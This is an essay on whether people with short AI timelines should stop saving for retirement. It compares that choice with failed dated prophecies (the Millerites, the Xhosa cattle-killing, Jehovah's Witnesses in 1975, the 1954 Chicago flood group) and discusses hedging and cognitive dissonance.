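# What failed doomsday prophecies teach about acting on short AI timelines

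## Dated predictions, short AI timelines and choices that cannot be undone

A 30-year-old who starts a new job in 2026 may have to decide whether to pay into a pension that pays out from 2060. The usual advice, to start early and leave the money alone, assumes that people will still exist in 2060 and still need money. Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) doubt one or the other. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2024), describes conversations with people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect things to go so well that they won't need the money, or so badly that everyone will be dead.

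*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), offers a blunt rule, which is to estimate the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time you retire and save that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. Someone who puts the chance at 90% would save almost as much as before. Someone who puts it at 20% would save a fifth of the normal amount and, if AI has not transformed the world by then, would retire with a fifth of a pension, unless they had revised the estimate along the way.

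Groups who expected the world to end by a certain date have faced this kind of decision many times, including a small circle in Chicago that expected a great flood in December 1954. People who expect AI to change everything soon are well aware of the comparison. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent worried about becoming "a crackpot who fails to prepare my children" for a fairly normal future, and recalled that many earlier groups had wrongly expected the world to end or change beyond recognition.

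### Transformative AI and short timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether for good or ill. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, the only two such transitions Karnofsky counted in roughly 10,000 years.

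Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI technology can meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. None of these requires consciousness or the full range of human abilities, but the bar is still very high. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

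A short AI timeline is a forecast that puts much of its probability on transformative AI arriving within about a decade. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years was not short in this sense. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 was a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less demanding than AGI, so it could arrive earlier.

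### Extinction, abundance and the loss of jobs

A short AI timeline is a prediction only about when advanced AI will arrive. People often confuse three expectations about what will happen after that, even though the three call for quite different ways of living.

Some people expect AI to kill everyone. If that happens soon, money saved for 2060 will be worthless, and so will a qualification that only becomes useful in the 2040s. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped saving for this reason, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. (A 401(k) is a US workplace retirement account.) Someone who expects extinction has reason to do the things they want to do in life sooner, or to put money and effort into preventing the disaster.

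Others expect such plenty that money stops mattering. Elon Musk told a podcast in January 2026 that nobody need worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would raise productivity so much (Fortune, 2026). Saving looks pointless here too, which is probably why people merge this expectation with that of extinction. But much of the other advice is reversed. Someone who expects AI to make everything cheap can put off a trip around the world, because it will cost less later; *How much money should we be saving for retirement* makes this point about "bucket lists" in general. Someone who expects extinction should take the trip now. Somebody who expects everyone to die by 2035 also has little reason to worry about cholesterol, whereas somebody who expects abundance has more reason than ever to stay alive until it comes.

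Abundance would also have to extend to major expenses such as housing. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, grants that cheaper services help a household but says that its pay and its biggest bills matter more. People would still need pensions if software were nearly free but housing were expensive.

Mass job loss, by contrast, is a reason to save. If wages may stop in 2032, the years before then are the time to do it. Even the forum post that recommends saving less makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their job soon, though it adds that the ability to change course quickly is probably worth even more than savings. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked the AI-focused forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reply made a similar point, that people who fear AI will create a permanent underclass should be trying to stay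 out of it, and that cutting their savings does not help. Having enough money may not be sufficient, however. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, turns to studies of retirees, which show what happens to people who no longer have work but have enough money.

It is also possible that none of this happens soon. A column in Jewish World Review in February 2026 described a future in which AI proves useful but slow to raise productivity, much like the internet, and the stock market falls and stays down for years. In that future, saving is plainly necessary. The columnist conceded that Musk would be right about saving if AI killed everyone, but thought that this should not decide anyone's retirement strategy. That is good advice for a reader who gives extinction a 1% chance, but much less obviously good for one who gives it 60%.

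People with short timelines usually hold some mixture of these expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes survey respondents, many of them junior AI professionals. Half expected AI to match people across most work by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. An answer above 10% could reflect anything from serious worry to near certainty, so the figure is little help in deciding how any of these people ought to live.

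### Irreversible choices and hedges

An irreversible choice is one that a person cannot undo later, or can undo only with great difficulty. A few choices cannot be undone at all. A woman who puts off having children from 32 until 45 may find that she no longer can, and a smoker who sees no point in quitting may get cancer. Having a child is also irreversible. More often, a choice can be reversed, but doing so gets harder with time. A student who drops out can enrol again ten years later, but may have a family to support by then. A lawyer who gives up a partnership can return to the law but probably won't get the partnership back.

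Skipped pension contributions fall into this expensive middle ground. Suppose the 30-year-old would have paid in $5,000 a year, skips the first ten years, and could have earned 5% a year above inflation. The missing $50,000 would have grown to about $213,000 by 2060. Making that up between 2036 and 2060 would take about $4,460 a year on top of the normal $5,000, or about $112,000 in all. The net loss is smaller than that because they had the $50,000 to spend in the meantime, but by 40 they may have other uses for the extra money they need to pay in.

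Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, made a similar choice after he joined RAND, a think tank close to the US military, in the late 1950s to work on nuclear strategy. *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn't Get to Leak*, a profile on the history site Bunk, reports that he

didn't bother to pay into RAND's very generous retirement plan because he so doubted that he and his colleagues would manage to save the world. His son Robert Ellsberg records that he died in 2023, in his nineties. His decision was not necessarily foolish, since he knew more about the danger than almost anyone, and the world may have escaped nuclear war only by luck. But even a fair estimate of the risk left a large chance that he would live long enough to benefit from the pension he had turned down.

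A hedge is an action that limits the loss if one's main expectation turns out wrong. The student can take a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, and the lawyer can keep a licence current. Somebody who wants to postpone having children can freeze eggs, which improves the chance of a later pregnancy but doesn't guarantee one. A person who doubts they will live to be old can still go to the doctor. The simplest hedge with pensions is to pay in less instead of nothing, which is roughly the conclusion of one reply in the LessWrong discussion *Rational retirement plans*.

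Hedging means giving something up, and part of that sacrifice is wasted if a person's main expectation comes true. The loss is sometimes smaller than people think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that Americans can generally withdraw retirement savings early for a 10% penalty plus tax. Hedging can make sense even for a pessimist. Another reply to Annapurna argued that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have a whole life ahead of them.

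### One date or many years

How much hedging makes sense depends on how sure a person is, and prophecy and forecasting usually differ in their degree of certainty. A dated prediction is a claim that a world-changing event will happen by or on a stated date. The purest form is the religious prophecy of the end of the world, which names one day and leaves almost no room for doubt. A dated prediction is disconfirmed when the stated date passes without the predicted event. When a prophecy names a single day, anyone can see whether this has happened.

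A forecast spreads its probability over many years, which expresses uncertainty better than naming a single date. In the Metaculus numbers above, forecasters gave a 75% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, the outcome they thought three times as likely will have happened, and it would be wrong to call that a failed prophecy. But spreading the probability also means that no single day's outcome is enough to show that a forecast was bad, and a forecaster can move the whole curve back a little every year without ever admitting a mistake.

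A common taunt is that people who really feared AI would stop saving and borrow as much as they could. Mowshowitz replies that this is a fair test of someone who says the world is definitely ending soon, but that someone who says it might end, at a time that is hard to predict, can sensibly go on doing most normal things. They would still have to repay a loan due in 2033 if that turned out to be an ordinary year.

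People run into trouble when they treat a probabilistic forecast as a fixed date. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, but makes no financial provision for the other 50%, is planning as if its arrival by then were certain.

### Why sacrifice makes a belief hard to drop

If the person is wrong, the theory of cognitive dissonance gives some reason to doubt that they will notice. Cognitive dissonance, a theory the social psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957, concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. As Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2020) explain in *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, Festinger held that this discomfort pushes people to resolve the conflict and to avoid information that would make it worse. They can change one of the conflicting beliefs, add new beliefs that ease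 the conflict, or decide that the conflict is unimportant. A smoker who knows that smoking kills can quit, look for flaws in the research, or decide that the risk matters little because everyone dies of something. The discomfort is stronger when the conflicting beliefs are more important.

The 30-year-old who stopped saving in 2026 may turn 40 in a world that has changed less than expected. They gave up ten years of pension savings because they believed everything was about to change, and that belief now conflicts with what happened. They can't get those years back, and dropping the belief would mean admitting that the sacrifice was for nothing. Concluding that the timing was slightly off hurts less. The theory therefore predicts that the more people have sacrificed for a belief, the harder they will find it to drop. This is consistent with experiments on effort justification, which found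 that people tend to value a goal more after doing something unpleasant to reach it.

If this is right, a hedge protects savings and also makes a mistake easier to admit. Someone who kept saving half the usual amount and changes their mind at 40 faces half the shortfall of someone who stopped saving. Mowshowitz gives a version of this argument as one reason to keep up a normal life even when the outlook seems bleak, since people find it hard to admit a mistake when the consequences of admitting it look too dire.

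However, Festinger did not specify which way of reducing dissonance people will choose in which situation, so a believer who leaves and a believer who becomes more committed can both count as examples of his theory. The basic theory certainly does not imply that disappointed believers will start trying to win converts. According to *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, most of the classic experiments also failed to vary the inconsistency that is supposed to cause dissonance. They instead varied things such as pay, pressure or effort, which should make dissonance stronger or weaker.

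Holding on to a belief after the predicted date passes is not always a sign of dissonance. A forecaster who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 can reasonably still be expecting it in 2030. To an observer, that forecaster may look the same as someone who still believes because they cannot bear to have given up a pension for nothing.

When people rearrange their lives around an expected transformation, we need to know what they lose if they are wrong, and whether they and their community can notice the mistake in time to do something about it. The community matters because people become more confident when those around them agree. Someone whose friends and colleagues all share the same short timeline will hear it confirmed every day, and may never learn how many of them are relying on each other's word.

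## Historical records: the Millerites, the Xhosa cattle-killing and the Jehovah's Witnesses

In the summer of 1844, followers of the American farmer William Miller adopted the date that made them famous, October 22 of that year. Miller himself did not accept the date until early October, when their certainty helped to persuade him that they must be right.

William Miller's movement ran its own newspapers, so historians can follow its reasoning almost week by week. Many records also survive of the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856 to 1857, in what is now South Africa, and of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected prophecies to be fulfilled in 1914 and again in 1975. In all three cases people gave up property or prospects because they expected the world to change very soon, but the kind of thing they gave up differed, and this greatly affected what happened to them.

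### The Millerites, 1843 to 1844

Miller was a prosperous farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State who in 1831 began speaking publicly about the end of the world. He based his argument on a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." Like many Protestant interpreters, he read each day as a year. He took the cleansing to be Christ's return to purify the earth, and he started counting in 457 BC, when a Persian king decreed that the Jews could restore Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave 1843.

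Many American Protestants of Miller's time expected the world to end, and respectable clergymen used the same methods of calculation, so none of this marked him out as a crank. Anyone with a Bible could check his calculation. From 1840 Joshua Himes, a Boston minister with a gift for publicity, spread the message through newspapers, printed charts and camp meetings.

Miller at first said only that Christ would come "about" 1843. When pressed, he settled on the year from March 21, 1843 to March 21, 1844. After that year ended uneventfully, some followers switched to a different Jewish calendar, which moved the end of the year to April 18, but that day passed as well. In May Miller confessed his error in print but said he still believed the day was near. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton 1985), a study of how religious groups cope with failed prophecies, gives the first date as October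 1843 and places the confession after the final disappointment. The order matters because Miller had already admitted one mistake in public before he accepted the date that ruined the movement.

The new date came from Samuel Snow, who had worked as an agent for an atheist newspaper before he read Miller's lectures and converted. Snow presented his case at a camp meeting in New Hampshire in August 1844. He argued that the Persian decree had taken effect in the autumn of 457 BC. Counting 2,300 full years from then leads to the autumn of 1844, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1. Christ had died at Passover, a spring festival, so Snow expected him to return on an autumn festival, the Day of Atonement, when the high priest of ancient Israel came out of the inner room of the temple to bless the people. The usual Jewish calendar put that day in September. Snow preferred the calendar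 of the Karaites, a Jewish group that tied the start of the year to the ripening of the barley, and their calendar put it on October 22.

Samuel Snow's argument for October 22, 1844 was better than Miller's, at least by the movement's own standards. It corrected a real arithmetic error, accounted for the failure of the spring dates, and replaced a vague year with a single day about ten weeks away. It also spread far faster than Miller's had.

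It is hard to say how many people believed the prediction. Melton uses an estimate of 50,000. American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now*, a popular history, says "hundreds of thousands" of Americans were persuaded that the world would end on a foreseeable date. The Millerites had no membership roll, and for years most of them stayed in their own Baptist or Methodist churches, so any total depends on whether it includes everyone who bought a newspaper and worried about the prediction.

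Some Millerites acted on what they expected. Farmers left crops in the ground because harvesting them would have meant admitting doubt. Shopkeepers closed their shops, and one in Philadelphia put up a notice saying he had done so in honour of the King of Kings. People paid their debts, confessed old wrongs and gave away goods they would no longer need. In a well-known Adventist story, a New Hampshire farmer named Leonard Hastings refused to dig his potatoes. Rot ruined much of the crop his neighbours had dug that autumn, but his potatoes were still sound when they were dug in November, and they sold for a good price. Believers enjoyed telling this story, but other farmers' unharvested crops froze.

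On the day, most Millerites waited quietly in homes and meeting places. Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, gathered his group in his barn. They prayed until midnight, according to Melton, and Edson later recalled that they wept until dawn. Adventists came to call the day the Great Disappointment.

Historians reject the picture most people have of that night, in which Millerites stood on hilltops and roofs in white "ascension robes", ready to float upwards. Newspapers printed such stories at the time, but Millerite editors denied them, and nobody produced good contemporary evidence of a single robe. Much of the later testimony came from reminiscences that Clara Endicott Sears collected for a book in 1924, 80 years after the event, often from people repeating what their parents had told them. The Adventist writer Francis Nichol rebutted these stories in *The Midnight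 Cry* (1944). He was defending his own church, but later historians with no such stake have agreed with him about the robes. The claim that Millerism filled the asylums is harder to judge. Doctors did record it as the cause of some admissions, but Millerism may equally have attracted people who were already ill.

The Millerites suffered real but limited material damage. Most still had the land or trade that had supported them before October, so a farmer might lose one harvest but keep the farm. Some families had a hard winter, and some had several. Within days of the failed date, Himes was asking local groups to look after members who had given their property away, so that they would not have to depend on neighbours who had mocked them.

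The movement broke up. An unknown number of people left, and some went back to their old churches. Others rescheduled, moving the failed date forward without changing the belief behind it. Melton mentions 1854 as one of the new dates, and reports that each failure left fewer people willing to accept the next date. Snow announced in 1845 that he was the prophet Elijah. Miller stopped calculating dates, and wrote to Himes in November 1844 that he had fixed on another time, which was today, and every day until Christ came. No passing day could disprove that prediction, and Miller still expected Christ's return when he died in 1849.

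Edson found a third response the next morning. He was on his way with a companion to comfort other Adventists when he decided that Miller and Snow had predicted the right day but the wrong event. On October 22, he thought, Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly temple to begin work that he had to finish before coming to earth. Melton calls this "spiritualization", in which believers reinterpret a visible event that failed to happen as an invisible one that did. Nobody could check this claim or refute it, and it let believers keep their calculation of the date. The group that adopted Edson's reading became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

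Melton regards this as the normal outcome and writes that most Millerites gradually came to accept Edson's view, but this is hard to reconcile with the membership figures. The Seventh-day Adventists had about 3,500 members when they organised as a church in 1863, and some of those had joined since 1844. Even by Melton's own estimate of 50,000 Millerites, the great majority must have gone elsewhere. Melton's criticism of *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues, is stronger. According to the book, the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but its leaders met in Albany that April to reorganise. Still, a movement can survive through a small offshoot even when most of its members have quit.

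After the prophecy failed, the remaining believers did not rush to convert others. Edson and his companions visited fellow believers. Many of those who accepted his explanation thought for several years that God had shut the door of salvation on October 22, which left almost nobody to convert. They began proselytizing in earnest only after they dropped that idea.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856 to 1857

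By 1856 the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people on the eastern frontier of Britain's Cape Colony, had fought the colony for generations and lost a great deal of land. The latest war had ended in another defeat in 1853. That year a ship brought European cattle infected with lung sickness, a contagious disease that kills an animal slowly by destroying its lungs. The disease reached Xhosa herds in 1855. One chief, Phatho, is said to have lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle, and he later became one of the prophecy's keenest supporters.

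In about April 1856 Nongqawuse, an orphan of about 15, went to scare birds away from the crops near the Gxarha River. She came home and said two strangers had told her that the dead would soon rise, bringing new cattle, new grain and an end to sickness. The strangers had also said that witchcraft had contaminated everything the Xhosa owned, so people had to kill their cattle, throw away their stored grain and stop planting. They also had to build bigger enclosures and grain pits to hold the new cattle and grain. Her uncle Mhlakaza, with whom she lived, took the message to the chiefs. Sarhili, the Xhosa king, visited the river that July and ordered his people to obey.

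Much of Nongqawuse's prophecy was already familiar to the Xhosa. In 1850 another prophet, Mlanjeni, had told them to slaughter cattle of certain colours. The idea of resurrection came partly from missionaries, who had been preaching it for decades. News had also reached the frontier that George Cathcart, the governor who had beaten the Xhosa in 1853, had died in battle in the Crimean War. Many people concluded that the Russians who killed him were black and were Xhosa warriors returned from the dead. People who had watched healthy cattle sicken one after another and heard that the governor's killers were on their way had more reason to listen to Nongqawuse than later readers tend to assume.

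The Xhosa sacrificed far more than the Millerites did. Cattle gave them milk, a large part of their diet, as well as meat, hides, bridewealth and standing. Stored grain fed them between harvests. A household that fully obeyed the prophecy killed its herd, emptied its grain pits and left its fields unsown through the 1856 planting season, so by the new year it had nothing to eat and nothing growing. The historian Jeff Peires, whose *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) is the standard account, estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed to some degree and killed about 400,000 cattle. Other estimates start at about 300,000.

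Many people first expected the dead to rise at the full moon in August 1856. The dead did not rise then or at the new year. The last date was in mid-February 1857, when the sun was supposed to behave strangely and a great darkness was to cover the earth before the dead appeared. People waited in their houses, but the sun rose and set as usual.

Each time a date failed, believers explained that the promise had depended on everyone's obedience and that not everyone had obeyed. They blamed the *amagogotya*, the "hard" or stingy ones who kept their cattle, and people who had sold animals instead of killing them. Melton, drawing on a 1972 paper by the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, lists blaming someone for interfering as one of the standard ways groups explain a failed prophecy. In most groups this does little harm, but the Xhosa remedy for a failed date was to kill more cattle, so each failure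 left people with less food and stronger reasons to hope that the next date would be right.

The Xhosa prophecy also made hedging look like sabotage, because believers thought a family that kept two cows in case the prophecy was false had stopped everyone's ancestors from returning. Neighbours and relatives put such families under heavy pressure, and as hunger spread they raided the remaining herds, which the owners had to defend. A Millerite who privately dug his potatoes, by contrast, risked at most his own salvation.

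Peires estimates that about 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home to look for food. In British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa country under direct British rule, the recorded population fell from 105,000 at the start of 1857 to fewer than 27,000 two years later. That fall includes people who left as well as people who died, and officials had no comparable count for Sarhili's own territory. The figure of 40,000 is therefore a reasoned guess, though nobody doubts that tens of thousands died.

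The colonial government made the disaster worse and profited from it. Sir George Grey, the governor, closed a private relief effort in King William's Town and had officials feed starving people only if they signed up to work for colonists. Nearly 30,000 registered for work in the colony in 1857. Grey imprisoned several chiefs on Robben Island and gave much of the emptied land to white settlers. Mhlakaza died in the famine. The British captured and questioned Nongqawuse, who lived until 1898.

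Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about the cause. Few now accept the claim by Grey's officials that the chiefs plotted to starve their people into attacking the colony, since people planning a war do not usually begin by destroying their food. Many Xhosa have held that Grey tricked the girl by hiding men in the reeds. Peires found no evidence that Grey started the movement, but plenty that he exploited it. He gave most weight to lung sickness. In his view, the slaughter made some sense to people whose cattle seemed likely to die anyway, and belief was in fact often strongest where the disease had been worst.

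Other scholars think Peires portrayed the Xhosa as too uniform. Timothy Stapleton argued in 1991 that the cattle-killing was partly a revolt by commoners against chiefs who had failed them. Helen Bradford (1996) asked why historians had paid so little attention to the prophet being a young woman and to the sexual offences her message condemned. Scholars also disagree about who Mhlakaza was. Peires identified him as Wilhelm Goliat, a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would explain the Christian elements. Sheila Boniface Davies (2007) re-examined the documents and argued that the two were different men.

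If lung sickness was the main cause, some of the slaughtered cattle would have died within a year or two anyway, and the prophecy did less damage than the totals suggest. But a partly diseased herd still gives milk, animals that survive an outbreak are often resistant afterwards, and lung sickness doesn't affect stored grain. The households that killed all their cattle and sowed nothing gave up their means of recovering if the prophecy failed. A person who skips ten years of pension contributions will be poorer at 70 but has decades to notice the mistake, while the Xhosa had only a few months.

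### The Jehovah's Witnesses, 1914 and 1975

The Jehovah's Witnesses grew out of a Bible-study movement that Charles Taze Russell founded in Pennsylvania in the 1870s, with some help from former Millerites. Russell's most important date was 1914, when he expected human governments to lose their right to rule and his early followers hoped to go to heaven. He calculated it by adding 2,520 years to 606 BC, his date for the Babylonian conquest of Jerusalem. He got the 2,520 from the "seven times" in the Book of Daniel, counting each time as 360 days and, like Miller, each day as a year.

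The prediction for 1914 failed, but a world war broke out that August, and the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses took it as confirmation that something had ended. It later taught that Christ had begun to rule in 1914, invisibly, from heaven. Hiram Edson had likewise explained the Millerites' failed date as an event in heaven. The year 1914 is still central to the Witnesses' beliefs.

A second prediction did the movement more damage. Joseph Rutherford, Russell's successor, announced that Abraham and other patriarchs would return to life in 1925. Attendance at the annual memorial service fell from about 90,000 that year to about 17,000 in 1928, although quarrels over Rutherford's leadership also drove people away.

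The expectation for 1975 came from a revision of Russell's chronology. Russell had calculated that 6,000 years of human history ended in the early 1870s. The First Book of Kings gives 480 years between the exodus from Egypt and the building of Solomon's temple, but Russell used 580, following a footnote which proposed that a scribe had confused two similar Hebrew letters. In 1935 a Witness magazine rejected this change as tampering with scripture. Without the extra century, Adam's creation fell about a hundred years later, and the 6,000 years now ended in the autumn of 1975. The 1914 date did not change, because the count for it began long after Solomon.

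In a 1966 book, the Watch Tower Society, which publishes the Witnesses' literature, drew attention to the new date and said how appropriate it would be for Christ's thousand-year reign to begin as the seventh thousand years did. Delegates at that summer's conventions soon noticed the passage. According to Watchtower's *Declaring the Good News Without Letup (1942-1975)*, Frederick Franz, a senior official, addressed whether this meant Armageddon would be over by 1975 and answered, "It could. But we are not saying." He told the audience not to be specific either, and then said that time was running out.

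The Society kept this up for nine years. It never stated outright in print that the world would end in 1975, but JWfacts' *1975*, a collection of quotations by critics of the organisation, shows that its caveats left little room for the date to be wrong. An article in 1968 said that the seventh period might not begin exactly in 1975, because Adam had lived for some time before the sixth "day" of creation ended, but that the gap might be only weeks or months. A regional official urged a convention in 1967 to "stay alive to seventy-five". In 1969 the magazine *Awake!* told young readers that they would never grow old or fulfil any career in the present world, and asked where the world would be by the time they had finished college.

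Some Witnesses planned accordingly. Kingdom Ministry's *How Are You Using Your Life?* (1974), an article in a newsletter for members, cited reports of people selling their homes and property so they could spend their time preaching, and called this "a fine way to spend the short time remaining". The number of American "pioneers", who committed to preaching 1,200 hours a year, had risen by 34% since February 1973, to 20,394. That November, *Awake!* said that many couples had decided not to have children for the time being. JWfacts adds that people cashed in pensions, cancelled health insurance and moved into caravans, but gives no figures.

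Some of these decisions were much easier to reverse than others. Someone who became a pioneer at 20 in 1973 could go to college at 23, if the family and congregation did not disapprove too strongly. Someone who sold a house in 1974 had to buy again while prices were rising fast. A woman who was 35 in 1968, when the talk of 1975 began to spread, and who put off having children to see what would happen, was 43 by the time she could be sure the prophecy had failed.

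The Witnesses are unusual among such groups because members report their preaching every month and the organisation publishes the totals. A "publisher" is a member who reports some preaching. JWfacts gives these worldwide averages:

| Year | Average publishers | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,656,673 | +3.8% |
| 1974 | 1,880,713 | +13.5% |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | +9.7% |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | +3.7% |
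| 1977 | 2,117,194 | −1.0% |
| 1978 | 2,086,698 | −1.4% |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | +0.5% |
| 1980 | 2,175,403 | +3.7% |

The number of publishers grew by 49% between 1970 and 1975, but by only 5% over the next five years. It fell by about 52,000, or about 2.4%, from 1976 to 1978. New members were still joining in those years, so the number who stopped preaching must have been larger than the net loss. Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector*, an unfriendly source, reports that baptisms dropped by a third in 1976.

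The averages hide large differences between countries. In South Korea the number of publishers fell by 26% between August 1975 and November 1978, according to one of the organisation's yearbooks, quoted by JWfacts. In a 1977 letter, the Society wrote that some Korean members had evidently been "very strong on the 1975 date". The yearbook describes only a slight decrease in Norway. The Korean letter suggests that congregations that had talked most confidently about 1975 lost the most people, but one country is weak evidence for a general pattern.

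Sociologists had noticed the same pattern earlier. Kelly (2025), in a review of the research on failed prophecy, cites Zygmunt (1970) on the Witnesses' earlier dates and Singelenberg (1989) on 1975 in the Netherlands. Both studies found that preaching declined after the dates failed. This counts against the popular idea that disappointed believers try harder to win converts. The Witnesses did preach harder than ever in 1974, but that was when they thought time was short. This needs no special theory, since people tend to work hard before a deadline they expect.

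Religion Watch reports that Stark and Iannaccone, a sociologist and an economist who studied the Witnesses' growth in the 1990s, also concluded that failed prophecies had hurt that growth. They expected the organisation to do better because it had become reluctant to name dates. It now has about nine million publishers.

The organisation was slow to accept responsibility. In July 1976 it told disappointed members that their own understanding had rested on wrong premises. Four and a half years after the predicted date, The Watchtower's *Choosing the Best Way of Life* (1980) expressed regret for statements that had made 1975 sound like "more of a probability than a mere possibility". It said that the people who had published these views also had to adjust them, but it offered no advice to anyone who had sold a house.

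George Chryssides, a scholar of religion, thinks this account is unfair to the Witnesses. In *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010), he objects that Festinger treated prophecy as a prediction that can fail, whereas the Witnesses see it as a way of understanding God's plan throughout history. His objection has considerable merit. Several of the "failed dates" that critics list, such as 1874, were interpretations of years that had already passed. The Witnesses did not simply push one date forward whenever it failed, as the story of the Hebrew letter shows, and they have set no new date since 1975. They therefore do not fit the definition of rescheduling very well.

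But Chryssides's objection applies better to the theologians than to the members. Franz may well have been interpreting sacred history, but the couple who sold their home took him to be telling them how much time they had left. Even Chryssides accepts that the events people expected in 1925 and 1975 did not occur. If a belief about timing leads someone to give up a house, it has to be judged as a belief about timing, whatever else it may be.

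### What archives can show about ordinary believers

Historians can establish what leaders said and when, which is how we know that Miller resisted the October 22 date and that Franz hedged. They can often find out what large numbers of people did, too. Monthly preaching reports are excellent evidence of how much Witnesses preached, but much poorer evidence of what they believed. A Witness who stopped reporting in 1977 may have lost faith, or may have been exhausted after three years of preaching 100 hours a month.

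The records usually don't show how many people made the largest sacrifices. *Kingdom Ministry* mentioned "reports" of members selling their homes, but nobody seems to have counted these members, or the Millerite farmers who left their crops in the ground. We remember the farmers because what they did was striking, but they may have been a small minority, with most believers bringing in the harvest anyway. In 2011, economists offered followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping money payable after his predicted date, to see how much they would accept immediately instead. No one made Millerites a similar offer of money payable after October 22.

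The records also depend on who wrote them. Edson set down his account of the morning after the Great Disappointment years later, when his insight had become a doctrine of his church. Colonial officers took Nongqawuse's statement while holding her prisoner and looking for proof of a plot by the chiefs. The best-known early account by a Xhosa writer, William Gqoba's, appeared in 1888, three decades after the famine. People who quietly went back to their old church or job had little reason to write anything. All three movements are famous partly because they were large or left successors, so survivorship bias affects which cases we study as well as which documents we have.

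The Jehovah's Witnesses keep good statistics, but Stark and Iannaccone complained in 1997 that social scientists had almost ignored them. They added that the one fine monograph on the Witnesses, James Beckford's 1975 study of British congregations, was more than 20 years old. Its fieldwork ended too early to record how those congregations reacted when their expectations for 1975 failed.

We often don't even know the names of the Xhosa involved. Gobo Fango, born in about 1855, is an exception. His mother died in the famine, and a white Mormon family found him on their land and took him with them to Utah in 1861. According to family tradition, they adopted him, but other records suggest that he was their servant. We know about him because he lived among people who kept records, first in Utah and later in Idaho, where white cowboys murdered him in 1886. No record survives of his mother's name,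 or of whether she believed Nongqawuse or only lived among people who did.

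## The Chicago flood prophecy of 1954 and what the archives show

Historians can rarely find out what ordinary believers were thinking on the night a prophecy failed. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined a small group of flying-saucer believers near Chicago under false pretences to be present when the group's prophecy failed in December 1954. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the failure had made the most committed members more convinced and keener to win converts.

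*When Prophecy Fails* became the most famous study of a failed prophecy, but it misreported its case. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, many of them from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. Kelly concluded that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew this. The evidence that the book is badly wrong is strong, but the evidence that its authors disbelieved their own conclusion is much weaker.

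### The story the psychologists told

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She believed that one of them, Sananda, was also Jesus. In 1954 she reported messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect the believers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group on saucers and the occult in East Lansing. Some followers left jobs, neglected their studies or gave away possessions.

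The psychologists read about the prophecy in a Chicago newspaper. They and several paid observers posed as believers, slipping away to the bathroom, the porch or a hotel room to write up their notes. In the book, they gave the believers false names, so Martin appears as Marian Keech and Charles Laughead as Dr Thomas Armstrong.

In their account, the group briefly sought publicity in late summer, then lost interest and turned away most reporters. On December 17 a man calling himself Captain Video, almost certainly a prankster, telephoned Martin to say that a saucer would land in her back garden at four that afternoon. The believers removed all the metal they were wearing and waited until about half past five. They later agreed that it had been a practice session. A second saucer, due in the early hours of December 18, did not come either.

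The main pickup was due at midnight on December 20. When nobody had come by then, someone noticed that another clock in the room still showed 11:55, but that clock also reached midnight and nobody came. The group sat for hours, mostly in silence, and at about 4 a.m. Martin began to cry. At 4:45 she received a new message saying the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers came to call it the Christmas message.

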